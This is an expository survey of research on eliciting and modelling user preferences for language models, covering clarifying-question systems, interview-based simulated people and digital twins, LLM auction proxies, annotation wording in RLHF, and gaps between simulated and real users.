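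Information gain has the same weakness in principle, as *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out. Wang and colleagues show that the weakness is limited if an answer never reveals more later in a conversation than it would have earlier. In that case, choosing one question at a time gets at least 63% of the information that the best possible set of questions would. In their experiments, planning several questions ahead did better than choosing one at a time in every comparison, but took more computing.

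REVOIR needs a lot of computation because it simulates a reply and a new answer for every question and hypothesis. On the ambiguous queries, it used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens per conversation with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 2,600 for the simple prompt. The extra computation may be reasonable if it spares the user several questions, but the user also has to wait for it.

All these methods depend on the model's estimates of what users want and how they would reply. Sensible choices don't prove that the estimates are right. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) notes that a model can act as Bayes' rule would recommend without computing anything like it internally, since many beliefs lead to the same choice. If a model badly underestimates the chance that a guest has a nut allergy, it will calculate that asking about allergies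 isn't worthwhile, and nothing in the conversation will reveal the mistake.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested some of this by having the simulated user dismiss a fifth of REVOIR's questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR doesn't account for such replies, but it still did well. They haven't tested it with real users, and Bose and colleagues haven't tested CAPE with them either. Wang and colleagues used real people's answers, but took them from existing records. Of these systems, only OPEN was tested with people who answered its questions live.

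In a small check of REVOIR's simulated user, nine people from the researchers' university read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. They also compared 96 pairs of final answers, one from REVOIR and one from the prompted model, and judged the two equally good in 39 pairs. Real users may therefore need fewer questions and corrections than the simulation implies, and may not notice small differences in the scores.

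## Interview-based agents: asking a person first, then answering for them

OPEN and REVOIR ask a few questions to finish one task. A system could instead interview someone once, at length, then use the transcript to answer later questions in that person's place. GATE did this on a small scale, with five-minute interviews about a single subject. Longer interviews might let a model predict what people would say on subjects the interviewer never raised. Other researchers have tried to make such predictions from social media records.

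The best-known attempt is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). It used a separate agent for each of 1,052 Americans, where an agent is a language model instructed to answer as one particular person.

### How the interview works

Each participant spoke aloud for about two hours with an AI interviewer that used GPT-4o. The interviewer followed a 99-question script, which Park and colleagues shortened from the one used in the American Voices Project, a large sociological interview study. The interviewer first asked for the person's life story and later covered subjects such as race and policing. The researchers chose a script others had written so that they couldn't tailor the questions to their own tests.

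Every scripted question had a time limit. After each reply, GPT-4o either moved on or wrote a follow-up question. For example, it would move on if a participant answered a question about their job with "I am a dentist", but it might ask about particular trails if they said they had enjoyed nature as a child in New Hampshire. It asked 82 follow-up questions on average, and participants spoke about 6,500 words.

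Each time, GPT-4o used the most recent 5,000 characters of the conversation and a running list of notes about the person, such as where they were born and whether they seemed outdoorsy. It didn't use the whole conversation because language models can overlook details in very long prompts.

### From transcript to prediction

Park and colleagues did not train a model on each person. They put the whole transcript into GPT-4o's prompt, along with notes that GPT-4o had written about it in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. The notes were meant to bring out things the person had implied without saying. To answer a new survey question, the agent then works in five steps:

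1. It decides which of the four experts best suits the question and adds that expert's notes to the transcript.
2. It describes the kind of person who would choose each option.
3. It considers why this participant might choose each one.
4. It compares these reasons.
5. It predicts an answer.

The participants and their agents answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and the 44 on a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with someone else, in which the human participants could win real money.

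### Dividing by a person's own consistency

Two weeks later, participants repeated everything except the interview. On average, they gave the same answer to only 81.25% of the survey questions. An agent can hardly be expected to match answers that the person would not repeat, so the researchers report a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent matches / share of answers the person repeats

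Suppose Ruth answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers two weeks later. Her agent matches 68 of the original answers, so its raw accuracy is 68% and its normalised accuracy is 68 / 80 = 0.85. Sam repeats only 65 answers, and his agent matches 60. Sam's agent has a lower raw accuracy than Ruth's, but its normalised accuracy is higher, at 60 / 65 = 0.92, because Sam's answers are harder to predict.

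These are the study's average results:

| Test | Agent | Same person two weeks later | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, share of answers matched | 68.85% | 81.25% | 0.85 |
| Personality, correlation | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Economic games, correlation | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The personality figure is slightly lower than 0.78 / 0.95 because the researchers calculated a ratio for each person and then averaged the ratios.

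Normalised accuracy can exceed 1, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that an agent predicts 85% of everything predictable about a person. Suppose Ruth would say "yes" to a question on 80% of days. Her answers on two separate days agree with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. An agent that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time, the most any agent could achieve on this question, and its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or 1.18. Ruth's inconsistency limits how accurate any preference model can be, but that limit (80%) isn't the same as the share of answers she repeats (68%).

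The ratio also includes matches made by chance. Random guessing would match 27% of the survey answers, for a normalised accuracy of about 0.33. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is people's own consistency, the agents score (68.85 − 27.03) / (81.25 − 27.03), or 0.77.

### How much the interview adds

Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a normalised accuracy of 0.71 on the survey. Agents given a short paragraph that participants had written about themselves scored 0.70. The interview therefore raised accuracy by about 14 points over a brief description.

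Much of that gain didn't require the full two-hour interview. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the agents still scored 0.79. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 0.83, so the agents relied mainly on the facts people had mentioned, not on how they spoke.

The original paper also concluded that interviews were better than surveys. The evidence for this became much weaker when the team revised the paper in April 2026 under a new title, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. In the revision, agents based on interviews reached 83% of people's own consistency, compared with 82% for agents based on surveys, 86% for agents based on both, and 74% for agents based only on demographic facts. On these figures, using interviews instead of surveys makes almost no difference to the predictions.

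The interview also made the agents' accuracy more even across political groups. When the agents had only demographic facts, their survey accuracy differed by 12.35 percentage points between the groups they predicted best and worst. The interview reduced this gap to 7.85 points.

The life-story interviews helped less with predicting behaviour than with predicting opinions. In the economic games, which involved choices such as how much money to share, the average error of the interview-based agents was not significantly different from that of the agents given only demographic facts or a short paragraph.

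Park and colleagues also had the participants and agents take part in five published experiments. The agents reproduced the same four of the five effects as the people did, but exaggerated all four. In a study of power and trust, the two experimental groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations among people and 2.97 among agents. Across the five experiments, effect sizes for people and agents correlated at 0.98, but the correlation falls to about 0.75 without one study that had a very large effect.

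### Digital twins built from questionnaires

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, used a long questionnaire instead of an interview. In four sessions lasting 2.4 hours in total, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about subjects such as their personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. The last session repeated 88 of the questions. GPT-4.1-mini then predicted each person's answers to those 88 from their other answers.

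These digital twins scored 71.72%, about 88% of people's own consistency of 81.72%. That ratio is slightly higher than for the interview-based agents. However, the scoring gives partial credit for near misses, so even random guessing scored 59.17%, or 72% of people's consistency. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and people's own consistency is 1, the twins score 0.56.

The twins also made some systematic mistakes, because the language model's own knowledge and attitudes replaced those of the person. One question described a vaccine with a 5% risk of death, against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. Another question asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, after mentioning either a high or a low number. People's guesses moved towards the number they had seen, while almost all the twins gave the correct answer,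 54.

Peng and colleagues then tested twins of the same participants in 19 new studies. Twins given a person's full record were almost as accurate as twins given only 14 demographic facts, and the correlation between twins' answers and their humans' answers was only about 0.20 (see the section on response forecasting). Answers also varied less among the twins than among the people on 154 of 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from its own human's, but only 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no information about anyone.

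GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, though newer, did no better overall than GPT-4.1. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics, so an average score overstates their accuracy for people outside these groups.

### Why both results can hold

An accuracy close to people's own consistency seems to contradict a correlation of 0.20, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose Ann and Ben rate three activities from 1 to 7, and a model predicts the average rating for both of them:

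| | Concerts | Ironing | Camping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction for both | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Every prediction is off by one point, so the model scores 0.83 for accuracy. Across the three activities, its predictions correlate at 0.98 with Ann's ratings and 0.87 with Ben's, because both prefer concerts to ironing. Yet the model fails to predict that Ann likes camping more than Ben does. To detect this failure, a researcher has to check, for each activity, whether the model predicts higher ratings for the people who like it more.

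Peng and colleagues calculated their correlations this way, across people, while Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions for each person. A model can do well on the second measure by predicting the answers most people would give.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested how far this explains the twins' good scores. The researchers predicted each person's answer using only the average of other people's answers to the same question. On the original Twin-2K-500 test, these predictions reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the twins in the researchers' reconstruction of the test. The average also beat the language model in three other data sets, by 1.1 to 1.9 points.

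The average has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which nobody has when the question is new. But if a method can get a score without any information about the person, getting that score is not evidence that a twin understands them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. Most of the models it tested stayed close to typical scores, and GPT-4 was only a limited exception.

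Ahn and colleagues did not test the interview-based agents against an average. On the survey, these agents clearly beat agents given only demographic facts, which is a better sign than the twins' results. But the interview and the survey both cover politics and race, so some predictions may have required little more than finding a related remark in the transcript. Peng and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check how much the interviews and the survey overlap, because the transcripts are not public.

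### The part of an answer that is distinctive

A twin could fail to predict how someone differs from the average because the person's answers are erratic. To test this, Ahn and colleagues used the questions that people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. They took each person's difference from the average answer and divided the variation in these differences into three parts:

| Part | Share of the variation | How much of it the twins recovered |
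|---|---|---|
| A general tendency to answer high or low | 6.4% | About a third |
| A stable response to the particular question | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Changes from one occasion to the next | 38.8% | None can be predicted |

Inconsistency therefore limits how accurate the twins can be, but they were far below that limit. More than 60% of what distinguished people from the average was stable, and most of that stable part was specific to particular questions. For example, someone may be unusually generous to strangers but unusually strict about queue-jumping, and a general description of their personality might suggest neither. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this question-specific part.

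The twins did better when the record was relevant. They used people's specific responses to explain 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about support for government policies, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions. The records may contain less information about those other subjects, or the model may not have used the information they did contain.

Some evidence suggests that the records contain more information than the language model used. A simple statistical model, which learned from other people how the records related to each answer, explained 15.35% of the variation in people's differences from the average, while the language model explained 5.28%. Like the average, the statistical model required other people's answers to the same question.

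Training the language model on human answers made it worse at matching answers to individuals. In the data from the 19 new studies, training raised the spread of the model's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the variation explained through people's specific responses fell from 4.31% to 1.71%, which means the model was assigning unusual answers to the wrong people.

Such mix-ups may not matter in a forecast for a whole crowd, although even the twins' averages were often wrong. Gallup, the polling company, is studying simulated responses but says they are not interchangeable with answers from people. An agent acting for one person needs to get that person's unusual preferences right, since a sensible default would miss them.

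### Proxies that bid in an auction

Auctions are a good example of this, because the right outcome depends on how bidders differ. Suppose one bidder values a tablet at $300 and another at $100. If a proxy reports the average, $200, for both, its average error may look tolerable, but the auctioneer can't tell who should get the tablet.

In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) designed proxies for combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on bundles of items. Bundles matter because a stylus may be worth little without a tablet. With six items there are 63 possible bundles, too many for most people to price one by one.

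Each bidder has a proxy, which keeps a list of bundles and their values. If the list gives $300 for a tablet and $380 for a tablet with a stylus, the proxy values any larger bundle containing both at $380 or more. The auction then works in rounds:

1. The auctioneer collects the lists and calculates who should get what, and at what price.
2. Each proxy reports whether its bidder is satisfied with that bundle at that price.
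3. If anyone is dissatisfied, their proxy updates its list and the auctioneer tries again.

A classical proxy learns the list through structured questions. It asks whether the bidder would prefer a different bundle at the current prices. If so, it asks what that bundle is worth, then removes one item at a time and asks again to find out which items matter. This eventually gives the exact values but takes many questions.

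Huang and colleagues added GPT-4o-mini in stages and counted the interactions each bidder needed before the auction reached 75% efficiency. At that point, the items are worth 75% as much to the people receiving them as they would be under the best possible division:

| Proxy | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Classical | 10 |
| Language model chooses the structured questions | About 10 |
| Language model also estimates values it hasn't asked about | 4 |
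| Language model also asks one open question at the start | 2 |

Letting the model choose the questions made little difference. Most of the reduction in questions came from prediction, since the model could guess that someone who wants a tablet for drawing will also value a stylus. The open question reduced the number further, but it counts the same as a request for a single price, even though it may take much longer to answer.

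Because a guess can be too high, the proxies reported only 75% of each estimated value to make overpaying less likely. An estimate of $200, for example, became $150. With these lower values, the bidder can also miss out on something they wanted.

The estimates were also too rough to find the best division of the items. Huang and colleagues solved this with a hybrid proxy that uses the language model for the first ten rounds, then switches to the classical questions and gives the old estimates less weight each time. It reached good outcomes quickly and eventually found the best one. But it needed about ten more interactions than the classical proxy to learn a bidder's values exactly, because some of the language model's questions were wasted.

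GPT-4o-mini simulated all 27 bidders and also played the proxies. The bidders' descriptions included dollar values for particular bundles and rules for valuing the others. Gemini 1.5 Flash derived similar values from the same descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions were clear. Few real bidders could describe their tastes so precisely. The study also assumed that everyone answered truthfully, though some real bidders might misstate their tastes to get a better price.

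The simulated bidders were also perfectly consistent, because the program calculated each bidder's value for every bundle in advance and used those stored values to answer the structured questions. A real bidder might value the same bundle at $300 in one round and $260 in the next. The classical questions could then not establish an exact value, and the proxy would need a way to decide whether the bidder had changed their mind or had never been sure.

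## Question wording: how the way of asking changes the preferences recorded

Most preference training asks people which of two options they prefer, a question they can interpret in different ways, unlike an auction proxy's request for a price. Someone comparing two unfinished chess games might choose the one where White has captured more pieces, or the one where White has made better decisions. Training a model on that choice requires assuming one interpretation, and if the assumption is wrong, the model will learn the wrong preference from a sincere answer.

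*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether researchers could get people to answer the way a preference model assumes. In the study's driving game, a van crosses a grid to reach a destination. Participants learned what everything in the game was worth, then watched pairs of short drives, usually three moves long, and chose one from each pair. A learning algorithm then tried to infer the values from those choices.

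### Partial return and regret

The usual assumption is that people compare partial return, which is the total reward collected during each drive. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare regret, or how far each drive departs from the best possible decisions:

regret = Σₜ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

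V*(sₜ) is the best total the van can still achieve from its position at step t. Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the best total it can achieve if it first makes the move aₜ. The difference is how much that move lowers the best achievable total, and regret is the sum of these differences.

Both models put their scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, σ:

- Partial return: P(drive 1 preferred) = σ( return₁ − return₂ )
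- Regret: P(drive 1 preferred) = σ( regret₂ − regret₁ )

Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 point but counts only once, and reaching the destination adds 50. One drive goes three squares away from the destination and picks up two coins, while the other goes three squares towards it and picks up none.

| | Coin drive | Direct drive |
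|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 8 | 2 |
| Best possible final score | −1 + 50 − 8 = 41 | −3 + 50 − 2 = 45 |
| Regret | 45 − 41 = 4 | 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that 88% of people will choose the coin drive. The regret model predicts that 98% will choose the direct drive.

Suppose someone chooses the direct drive because it is better driving, and the algorithm assumes partial return. Both drives have three moves, so the only difference it can count is the coins. It lowers its estimate of what a coin is worth, perhaps below zero, even though the person doesn't dislike coins.

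Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 choices from 50 people in the same kind of game. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did, and the reward functions learned with regret led to better driving.

Under partial return, choices between drives of equal length also can't determine which set of rewards is right. For example, adding 2 points to the reward for every move raises the score of any three-move drive by 6, so the predicted choice between two such drives stays the same. But each ordinary move now earns a point instead of costing one, so the best strategy is to drive around forever. By contrast, Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret would be enough to find a reward function with the same best strategies as the true one.

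### Three ways to change the answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards each model in three ways, comparing them each time with a control group.

First, they showed some participants each drive's partial return beside it, labelled "score", and showed others its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". They didn't tell participants to use these numbers, and everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" This was only a proof of concept, because a developer who already knew the true rewards wouldn't need to ask.

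Second, they trained each participant to judge drives by calculating either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score". Participants practised on 18 pairs and got feedback on 12 of them. In a follow-up, people learned the rule in the driving game and then judged drives in a space game with different rewards.

Third, they changed only the question:

- Control group: "Which path do you prefer?"
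- Towards partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- Towards regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of answers that matched each model's favoured drive. The first figure in each cell is for the control group and the second is for the people steered towards that model:

| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
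|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the quantities and training people in the same game both moved answers significantly towards either model. Only the training in partial return carried over to the new game. People trained in regret found it harder to focus and felt less able to calculate the answer, so the researchers suspect fatigue. Asking about immediate outcomes also had a significant effect, but asking about decision-making did not. In all four control groups, answers already matched regret better than partial return, so there was less room to move them towards regret.

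The researchers also changed the question, so the training result is less surprising. They asked people trained in partial return which path had "the highest score so far", which is closer to an arithmetic problem than a question about preference.

The effect of wording alone matters more in everyday practice, but the evidence for it is thin. The significance tests compared hundreds of answers, but these came from only nine people per group. If two of those nine had followed the partial-return rule perfectly and the other seven had answered like the control group, the match would still have risen to about 65%. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited for this experiment, mainly for misunderstanding the game.

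A question's wording can also have an effect its designers didn't intend. In another version of the game, the van could enter one tunnel and come out of another at random, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider where the van ended up, including any luck. The question didn't significantly move answers in that direction, but it did move them significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

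### What happened to the fitted reward model

To find out whether the new answers were more useful, the researchers fitted reward functions to them and calculated the best driving strategy under each. They scored a strategy as

(its average return − return from random driving) / (best possible return − return from random driving)

and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. They repeated this with many subsets of the answers and counted how often the result was near-optimal.

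Displaying the quantities generally made near-optimal driving more common for both models. So did changing the question, even for regret, where the answers hadn't changed significantly. Training in regret also helped in both the old game and the new one. The researchers compared curves without running a significance test, so the smaller improvements may be due to chance.

Training people in partial return made their answers much more consistent with that model, but in the original game the fitted reward functions were poor. This was probably because the data had too few pairs in which one drive reached the destination early. Such pairs help determine the constant added to every move's reward. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind made near-optimal driving more common. Answers that fit the model's assumptions can therefore still contain too little information to learn a good reward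 function.

### The same problem in language-model training

The choice between the two assumptions makes little practical difference in most language-model training, because annotators usually compare single responses instead of sequences of decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect it to matter more as training moves to longer tasks.

Clarifying questions are an example, because they help only later. An annotator told to choose the response with the better immediate outcome would probably reject "Which football do you mean?", while one told to choose the better decision might prefer it. Both could want the same thing from an assistant, but a developer who pooled their answers would mistake the difference in instructions for a disagreement about values.

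*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the wording of these instructions among the choices every developer has to make. It notes that developers make these choices in strikingly different ways and often explain them only partly or not at all.

### Whether steering changes the preference itself

Steering people's answers can be justified because an algorithm must assume how people answer, and a good question can get them to answer that way. Partial return is also simpler to learn from, so a developer might reasonably ask for answers that fit it. Different questions can also provide complementary information. For example, comparing outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while comparing decisions shows that buying the ticket was unwise.

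Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond to the objection that a developer who trains people to answer in a certain way is shaping the preference the answers are supposed to reveal. They say they try to change how people turn their values into a choice, without changing the values. Someone asked about immediate outcomes can report that the coin drive scored higher and still want the van to reach its destination. The algorithm uses the answer to work out what coins and moves are worth, then plans the whole route.

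The reply works well for the game, where the researchers had assigned the values and could compare the fitted rewards with the true ones. Even there, people followed a rule they didn't fully accept. They rated how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Those trained in partial return averaged 4.2, and those trained in regret averaged 6.3. The preferences they gave are useful only to someone who knows which rule they were following.

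Developers have no list of true values for a real user's taste in recipes or writing, so they can't easily tell whether a new question clarified an existing preference or changed it. GATE's check for shifted answers compared only group averages, which can't show which of the two happened to an individual user.

### Preferences people construct while answering

The reply also assumes that people have settled values before anyone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. Drawing on decades of psychology and survey research, they describe two ways this can happen:

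- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant.
- A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A different wording can bring different considerations to mind and produce a different answer. For example, people choose differently when they hear about a 90% survival rate than when they hear about a 10% death rate.

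Many elicitation methods assume that people already have preferences before they are asked, rather than forming them as they answer. Confusingly, *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase in its title to mean building a statistical model of a person, and it assumes that the person answers from a preference model that already exists.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in PRISM, a large collection of conversations with language models. They found 44 cases in which one person rated the same response to the same message at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The researchers suggest that this answer could seem balanced on one occasion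 and evasive on another. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

Some of these cases have simpler explanations. PRISM participants rated up to four responses side by side, so the same greeting might have earned a high score beside three bad replies and a low score beside three good ones. The person's preference would then have been stable, but they would have used the scale differently.

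A second data set gives more direct evidence about wording. People rated how harmful various requests were, and the researchers picked out three pairs they judged to mean the same thing. In 70.8% of cases, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls 100 and a more technical version 0. Inattention could explain part of this, but the researchers say inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks.

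Each of these problems has a different remedy. A developer can give less weight to answers from people with no opinion, but should ask a better question if the wording is at fault. Repeating a question, as in the studies of people's own consistency, will expose many unstable answers. But if one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", repetition won't reveal the difference, because both will appear reliable.

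### Preferences in a survey and in conversation

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) also makes it possible to compare what people say they want with what they reward. Before using any model, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries rated how important it was that an AI be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. After each conversation, they rated their favourite opening response on the same qualities and said how much each quality had mattered in choosing it.

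People's reasons for a choice correlated strongly with how well they thought the response had performed, but only weakly with their priorities in the survey. Kirk and colleagues caution that the topic, the models or the design of the task may have contributed to this result. For example, someone can value creativity in general but not want it when asking about a tax deadline.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) made a related comparison by counting keywords in people's own words. Tone came up in 25.5% of PRISM's survey records but in only 3.6% of the reasons annotators gave for choosing between responses in another data set. Fairness came up in 11.5% and 0.7%, respectively. Different people did different tasks in the two data sets, so the figures can't show that anyone's preferences changed. They suggest that a general question brings out concerns that people seldom mention when comparing two particular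 responses.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 PRISM ratings to find out why the survey predicted so little. Part of the reason is how researchers measure a quality. People who said they prioritised a quality didn't give noticeably more weight to text measures of it, such as a count of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. But they did give higher ratings to responses from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. Their survey answers were therefore meaningful, but of little use for predicting which features of a text would please them.

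Length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, was the feature most strongly linked to ratings. Among responses to the same message, those one standard deviation longer tended to score 5.6 points higher out of 100, even though PRISM had told the models to stay under about 50 words. Longer responses also seemed more factual to participants, so a person who asked for facts may have been rewarding length without realising it.

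Participants' concrete comments were more informative about their length preferences than their survey answers were. Those who had asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. An assistant may therefore learn more from asking "Was that too long?" than "How important is it that I'm concise?" Even so, the largest improvement Chen and colleagues got from any personal information in predicting a person's choices was only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general added 1.11.

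### The statistical case against copying observed preferences

If recorded preferences depend so much on how they are collected, a developer might decide not to treat them as the target. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue for something close to this in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, citing Kirk and colleagues' finding as motivation. They object to fitting a system to observed human behaviour before release, as RLHF does. They would rather fit it to explicit principles chosen in advance, or correct it after training, when people can inspect what it does.

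In survey statistics, collecting more answers reduces random error, but not the errors that come from asking the wrong people or asking in the wrong way. If respondents tend to agree with statements or pick the first option, that bias will be as strong in a million answers as in a thousand. A model trained on those answers learns the bias too, and it is then hard to separate from everything else the model has learned.

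People's preferences also change in response to the systems that learn from them. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may come to expect long answers with bullet points and reward them in the next round of training. Rodemann and colleagues call this reflexivity. The preferences a developer measures may therefore come partly from the previous model.

Their third argument concerns consistency. Most people accept that anyone who prefers cream sauce to tomato and tomato to pesto should prefer cream to pesto. In experiments, people often break this rule, especially when there are many options. Rodemann and colleagues think a system that copied such choices would be imitating a lapse of attention instead of serving the person's interests. They recommend a method that never asks about a preference it can infer from earlier answers. Once someone has chosen cream over tomato and tomato over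 pesto, it records that they prefer cream to pesto.

This guarantees a consistent record, but the record may still be wrong. If the person would have chosen pesto over cream, one of the three answers must be a mistake or depend on the situation, and the method can't identify which. Skipping that question also shaped the recorded preference.

The paper's own experiment shows how hard it is to avoid relying on observed preferences. It compared two ways of generating text from the same model. One scored higher on rules for coherent and varied writing, and the other produced text statistically closer to human writing. Human evaluators found the first more coherent in 66% of comparisons and more fluent in 59%. This is evidence against imitating human text, but the researchers got it by asking people which text they preferred.

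Rodemann and colleagues acknowledge that training on human feedback has made models more useful. Their principles are better suited to ruling out bad rankings than to finding the right one for a particular user. For example, a ranking that puts cream sauce first is as consistent as one that puts tomato first, and only the user can say which matches their taste.

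## Simulated users compared with real ones

Researchers have trained or tested most question-asking systems on users played by language models. ALOE, STaR-GATE and CollabLLM all learned from simulated users, and the tests of CAPE and REVOIR used them too. Simulated users are cheap and always available, but their replies determine what an assistant practises. If every simulated user gives a clear answer, the assistant never learns what to do when someone says "I don't mind" or stops replying. Testing the assistant on similar simulated users won't reveal the problem.

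Several studies from 2026 compared simulated users directly with real ones.

### Replacing the simulated customer with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses tau-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline or an online shop. In each task, the customer follows written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent can look up and change records but must follow company policy. At the end, a program checks whether the database contains exactly the right changes.

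A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues instead recruited 451 adults in the United States and collected three human conversations for each of 165 tasks. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation, so any difference in the results came from the customers.

The participants were also playing a role, with their wishes written out for them. The study therefore compares how people and models communicate a goal they already know, which is easier than working out what they want.

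### How the User-Sim Index works

The User-Sim Index, or USI, measures how closely a simulator resembles people. It is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them cover behaviour:

- Communication style includes the length and politeness of messages.
- Information pattern is how much detail the user gives, and how early.
- Clarification includes expressing doubt and asking what the agent means.
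- Error reaction includes frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

Each of these combines several measures. If a simulator's value on one measure is M and the human value is H, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so a simulator scores 67 whether it is polite twice as often as people or half as often.

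The outcome score compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, found the gap in success rates at each level, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. An average gap of 0.10 gives a score of 90. The rating score measures how closely a model's survey answers about a conversation match the participant's own.

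| Score | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Outcome | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Rating | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| USI | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

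DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest USI of the 31 simulators. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

The overall index can hide important differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote very little like a person, but the agent's success rates with it differed from those with people no more than they differed between one group of people and another. It might be a reasonable choice for estimating how often an agent succeeds, but it did much worse on the information and clarification scores, which matter more for training an assistant to ask questions.

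### An easier customer

The simulated customers were generally more cooperative than people and varied less in style. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant wrote only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns instead of eight. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

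People also reacted more bluntly to mistakes than simulated users did. When the agent opened the wrong airline booking, the human participant repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and suggested adding bags to that booking anyway.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with the four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty following the task instructions. One of the four, a version of the HumanLM system for predicting people's online comments, had the lowest USI of all, at 46.9.

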